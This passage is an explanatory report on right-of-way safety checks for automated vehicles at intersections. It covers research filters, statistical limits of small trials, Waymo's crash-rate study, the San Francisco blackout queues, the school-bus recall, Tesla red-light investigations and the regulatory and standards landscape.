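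| Version | Collisions with no obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and training with delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, but no training with delays | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Training with delays, but no filter | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the table, both parts appear to have helped. However, Smith and colleagues do not report the number of hardware trials, and every version had the same collision counts on both tracks, which would be surprising in independent physical trials. The filter keeps cars apart but does not decide which goes first, a decision that matters more at an intersection than on a highway.

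Messages between the cars took 10 to 20 milliseconds to arrive, but each car sent only five a second. Information could therefore be about 220 milliseconds old just before the next message arrived. Smith and colleagues expect delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds on public-road networks, excluding the gap between messages. A study that reports only transmission time can greatly understate the age of the information.

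In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a human driver could override a policy while it learned to drive a physical vehicle. The driver took over often during the first 10,000 training steps. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route without help, and in a later test on another route it got through an intersection with heavy traffic. This does not show that a fixed entry rule would have worked equally well, because a person can recognise unusual dangers and judge other drivers' intentions.

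A newer filter is designed for learned policies at intersections, but its published tests use simulations and recorded traffic. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) have each car predict what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. The filter is a projection that keeps this braking option available. They used the same prediction to shape the reward in early training, and used the filter to prevent collisions when they continued training the policy on new maps.

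In simulations of a real intersection and a real roundabout, the filter prevented every collision. A test based on recorded roundabout traffic included 1,264 human-driven vehicles, which covered 115 kilometres. The filtered policies had no collisions in this test, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. At the crash rate Caltrans reports for urban highways, human drivers would have about one crash in 15,000 samples of that length, so the lack of collisions is only weak evidence of how the policies compare with human drivers on safety.

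The filter's guarantee also assumes that all the automated cars cooperate and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. The 0.4-second delay in the Lexus tests would violate the second assumption. A physical test of this filter would therefore need to vary message delay, count collisions, and check whether the cars still crossed without long waits.

### How much a few dozen trials can prove

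A small test can reveal a large and consistent error, as when crossings with Marvin showed that a margin of zero seconds was too small. Testing can also show that a computer finishes its calculations in time and that particular brakes respond roughly as the model assumes.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. The Lexus supervisor had no collisions in 28 trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the earlier 95% bound. The 127 BMW experiments would give a limit of about 2.3% only if they were independent trials of the same kind.

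These failure rates come from staged conflicts, and such conflicts are much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one crossing in 10,000 needs an override, a 10% failure rate would cause 10 crashes per million crossings, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.45 for human drivers. After 3,000 staged conflicts without a collision, the upper limit on the crash rate would fall to 0.1 per million crossings. At ten minutes per trial, this would take 500 hours, which is expensive but far more practical than waiting for the conflicts to occur in traffic.

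Even 3,000 trials would support that limit only for the kinds of conflict tested. Trials with the same two cars on a dry track, for example, would not show what happens with worn brakes or on ice. Similarly, the longest delay measured in 28 trials may not be the longest that can occur, so a safe mechanism also needs a way to handle messages that arrive later than expected.

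## Robotaxis at intersections on public roads

Robotaxi fleets drive far more than any test programme could. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week by that October. NHTSA opened its first investigation of how Waymo's cars behave near school buses the same month. That much driving exposes rare failures that 28 staged trials would probably miss. But no company is known to run part of its fleet without a conflict resolution mechanism for comparison, and outsiders know little about the mechanisms in use.

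### What the companies disclose

Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia each describe a check placed over a learned planner. Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* describes a large learned model that generates trajectories and a separate layer in the car that checks them. Mobileye applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to the manoeuvres its driving policy proposes. In January 2026, Nvidia described software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, in parallel with a conventional safety system that limits what the network can do. The CLA still needs an attentive driver, so it is not a robotaxi.

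Tesla relies mainly on a neural network. According to the early 2024 release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, a single end-to-end network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. It is unclear from the notes whether any hand-written code still checks the network's output.

These descriptions are too short to show whether a check masks unsafe actions, replaces them or projects them onto safe ones, or how many safe actions it blocks. Mobileye has published its formulas, but a manufacturer chooses the values used in them.

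NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains one of the most specific public accounts of a right-of-way rule in a working robotaxi. The account exists only because the rule failed, and Waymo had to explain why its cars drove past stopped school buses. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society argues that the company should be much more forthcoming about such incidents.

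### Crash rates at intersections

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study covers driving with nobody behind the wheel up to the end of January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human-driven vehicles of the same type, on the same types of road and in the same areas.

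| Crashes between vehicles at intersections | Reduction compared with human drivers | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 96% | 87–99% |
| With an airbag deployment | 91% | 76–98% |

Even at the end of the first interval least favorable to Waymo, its crash rate is about an eighth of the human rate. Of the 11 crash types in the study, this one contributed the largest total reduction. Outsiders can check the crash reports, which come from NHTSA's public files, but the mileage figures come from Waymo.

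These figures measure the whole vehicle and the service around it. Waymo's cars replace human drivers who may be drunk, texting or deliberately running red lights. Monitoring the road and obeying signals might account for much of the reduction, even without any check on the car's planner. Better sensors, emergency braking, remote staff and the choice of when and where to operate could also contribute.

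Measuring the effect of the conflict resolution mechanism alone would require a comparison like the ablation in Colorado Springs. A company would not switch off a safety check in a car carrying passengers, but it could record every case in which the check changed the planner's decision and simulate what would have happened without the change. The number of such changes per million miles would be more informative about the mechanism than the crash rate is.

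The study also covers older software. Its data end seven months before the release that caused the school-bus failures, and they include just over half of the miles Waymo had driven by July 2025. A crash rate leaves out failures that don't cause a collision, including most of the problems in San Francisco that December.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where the first vehicle to stop goes first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

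The queues came from a second rule, under which a car at a dark signal sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent before proceeding. The car waits for the reply, which usually comes quickly, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their normal volume.

Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 20 a minute. Most cars get a quick answer at 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo has not published the real figures for that evening. Stationary cars also block lanes, and the congestion may lead other cars to ask for help.

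The city gives its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic signals begin to fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual volume |
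| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car on its route delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about autonomous vehicles than at any other time that day |

Suspending the service stopped new trips, but it didn't clear the cars already on the street.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that officially count as needing outside help, totaling at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Somebody had to fetch the car after the remaining stops, of which there were up to 64.

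SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city admits it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. It also thinks its records miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

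In the simulated Colorado Springs blackout, by contrast, robot vehicles prevented gridlock when they made up half the traffic. They never had to wait for a person's permission, and there were enough of them to regulate the other vehicles. In San Francisco, the 829 robotaxis were spread over a large area and 11 hours, so they were probably a small minority at most intersections. The power cut therefore points to an untested assumption in the simulation, that robot vehicles will keep making their own decisions when the lights fail, but doesn't refute its result.

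Waiting for confirmation reduces the risk of entering at the wrong moment but does not guarantee that the car will ever enter, which is the liveness problem from the formal proofs. A specification that always counts Stop as safe leaves out the harm a stopped car can do, such as blocking an ambulance. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles generally stop when they are unsure. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

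Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queues, but more cars will cross without confirmation.

### School buses and a disputed fix

The rule for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights is stricter than ordinary right of way, because other drivers must stay stopped until the lights go off and the stop arm folds back. Waymo's cars had a feature for following this rule, but they also had one that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

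In autumn 2025 the two features came into conflict. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off again while the stop arm was still out. According to the NHTSA recall report, the software already had the feature for not impeding others when a release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions caused the cars to calculate wrongly that they were in the way. A fixed rule can therefore start to fail when a learned or computed input to it changes, even if nobody edits the rule.

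Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all the affected cars so that they now prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions resulting from the fault.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

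The November update could not have prevented this, because the error was human. The car's first decision, to stop, was correct, but the agent, who was effectively part of the safety check, approved an unsafe action. The agent's confirmation in Austin came in time but was wrong, while the same kind of confirmation in San Francisco came too late.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

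Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that "most" is hard to interpret without the counts, which NHTSA keeps confidential. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix. The query came nearly a year after the fix, or about eight and a half months excluding the summer holidays. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, and NHTSA counted them up to the query, the monthly rate fell by about two thirds. Waymo's mileage probably also grew during that time, so the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

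The fix may have removed one cause and left others, which would still be a poor result for a rule that vehicles are supposed to follow every time a bus stops. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March.

### Teslas that entered on red

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, which requires a human driver to supervise it. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and collided with another vehicle. These figures come from a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which Sina reposted as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

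Some owners complained that the system misread traffic signals, and others that it did not come to a full stop at a red light. A mask that removes Go on red would address the second fault but not the first, because it leaves Go available when the system misreads a red light as green. A rule placed over a learned policy usually depends on learned perception, so a perception error can make both the rule and the policy fail.

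The reports don't give a failure rate because they omit the number of red lights at which the system stopped correctly. They also concern software supervised by a human driver, who had a chance to brake in each of the six crashes. NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (September 2026) describes further incidents in the year after the inquiry opened.

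*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirm that the car's driver assistance was on.

Tesla's driverless taxis are a separate and much smaller group. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts their number at about 1,000. In October 2026 the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate.

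### Stopped cars in Phoenix

A robotaxi that follows every rule for entering an intersection can still be hit by a driver who doesn't. On 16 November 2026, two Waymo cars were standing at an intersection on Van Buren Street in Phoenix when an oncoming SUV hit one of them at speed. The impact pushed that car into the second Waymo, in the next lane, and it also hit the vehicle behind it. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Local reports collected in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* identify the most seriously injured person as the SUV's driver. Police think speed may have been a factor and are still investigating.

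A mechanism for deciding which car enters first could not have prevented this crash, because the Waymo cars were already waiting. Moving out of the way would have been difficult. If an SUV is 60 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, a stopped car has three seconds before impact. Moving 5 metres at an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared takes 2.2 seconds, which leaves 0.8 seconds to recognise the danger and choose a direction. Driving forward could also take the car through a red light into cross traffic, which an entry rule would normally forbid. A mechanism with no exception for emergencies could block the only escape, although nothing suggests that this happened in Phoenix.

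In June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, according to the crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In September, another SUV crossed three lanes at an intersection in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo head-on as the Waymo slowed to yield, according to a report in the same register.

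Crashes that other drivers caused have to be counted to measure how safe it is to ride in the car, although someone judging the mechanism might leave them out. Excluding them would also hide any tendency of cautious cars to stop where people don't expect it. Kusano and colleagues count crashes regardless of fault.

### What regulators and standards ask for

NHTSA's main source of robotaxi crash data is its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. Waymo had to report the Los Angeles crash because someone went to hospital. When one of its cars struck a child near a school in January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later.

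The order requires companies to report crashes. They don't have to report when a car passes a school bus or blocks an ambulance without touching anything, or how often a safety check overrode the planner. The street names are blacked out in the public copy of the Los Angeles report, so readers can't look up which signs or signals controlled the intersection.

UN rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, require more than US rules do before a vehicle goes on sale. Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, where crossing conflicts are rare. A broader draft on automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in January 2026, covers intersections. It requires the manufacturer to present a safety case and show that the system follows local traffic rules and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful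 human.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that Koopman helped to write, sets out what such an argument should cover for an autonomous vehicle. It does not prescribe a mechanism or a maximum crash rate. If a developer claims that a car always yields when it should, the developer would have to explain how the car recognises those situations and what happens when it fails to recognise them. For Waymo, a complete argument would have to cover its remote agents, including their error rate and response time under load.

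IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of behaviour by other drivers that a safety model must at least consider, such as how fast they may be travelling and how hard they may accelerate or brake, but developers have to choose the values for these speeds and rates themselves.

Those numbers matter a great deal at an intersection. Suppose car A needs 2.5 seconds to cross a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour, and its developer assumes that nobody exceeds the limit by more than 20%. A vehicle 60 metres away would then need at least 3.2 seconds to arrive, so A may go. If that vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, it arrives after two seconds and hits A. Assuming a speed of 30 metres per second would prevent this, but A would then need a gap of 75 metres instead of 47 every time it crossed, and on a busy road it might wait a very long time. IEEE 2846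 leaves that choice to the developer, but it gives regulators a specific number to ask about.
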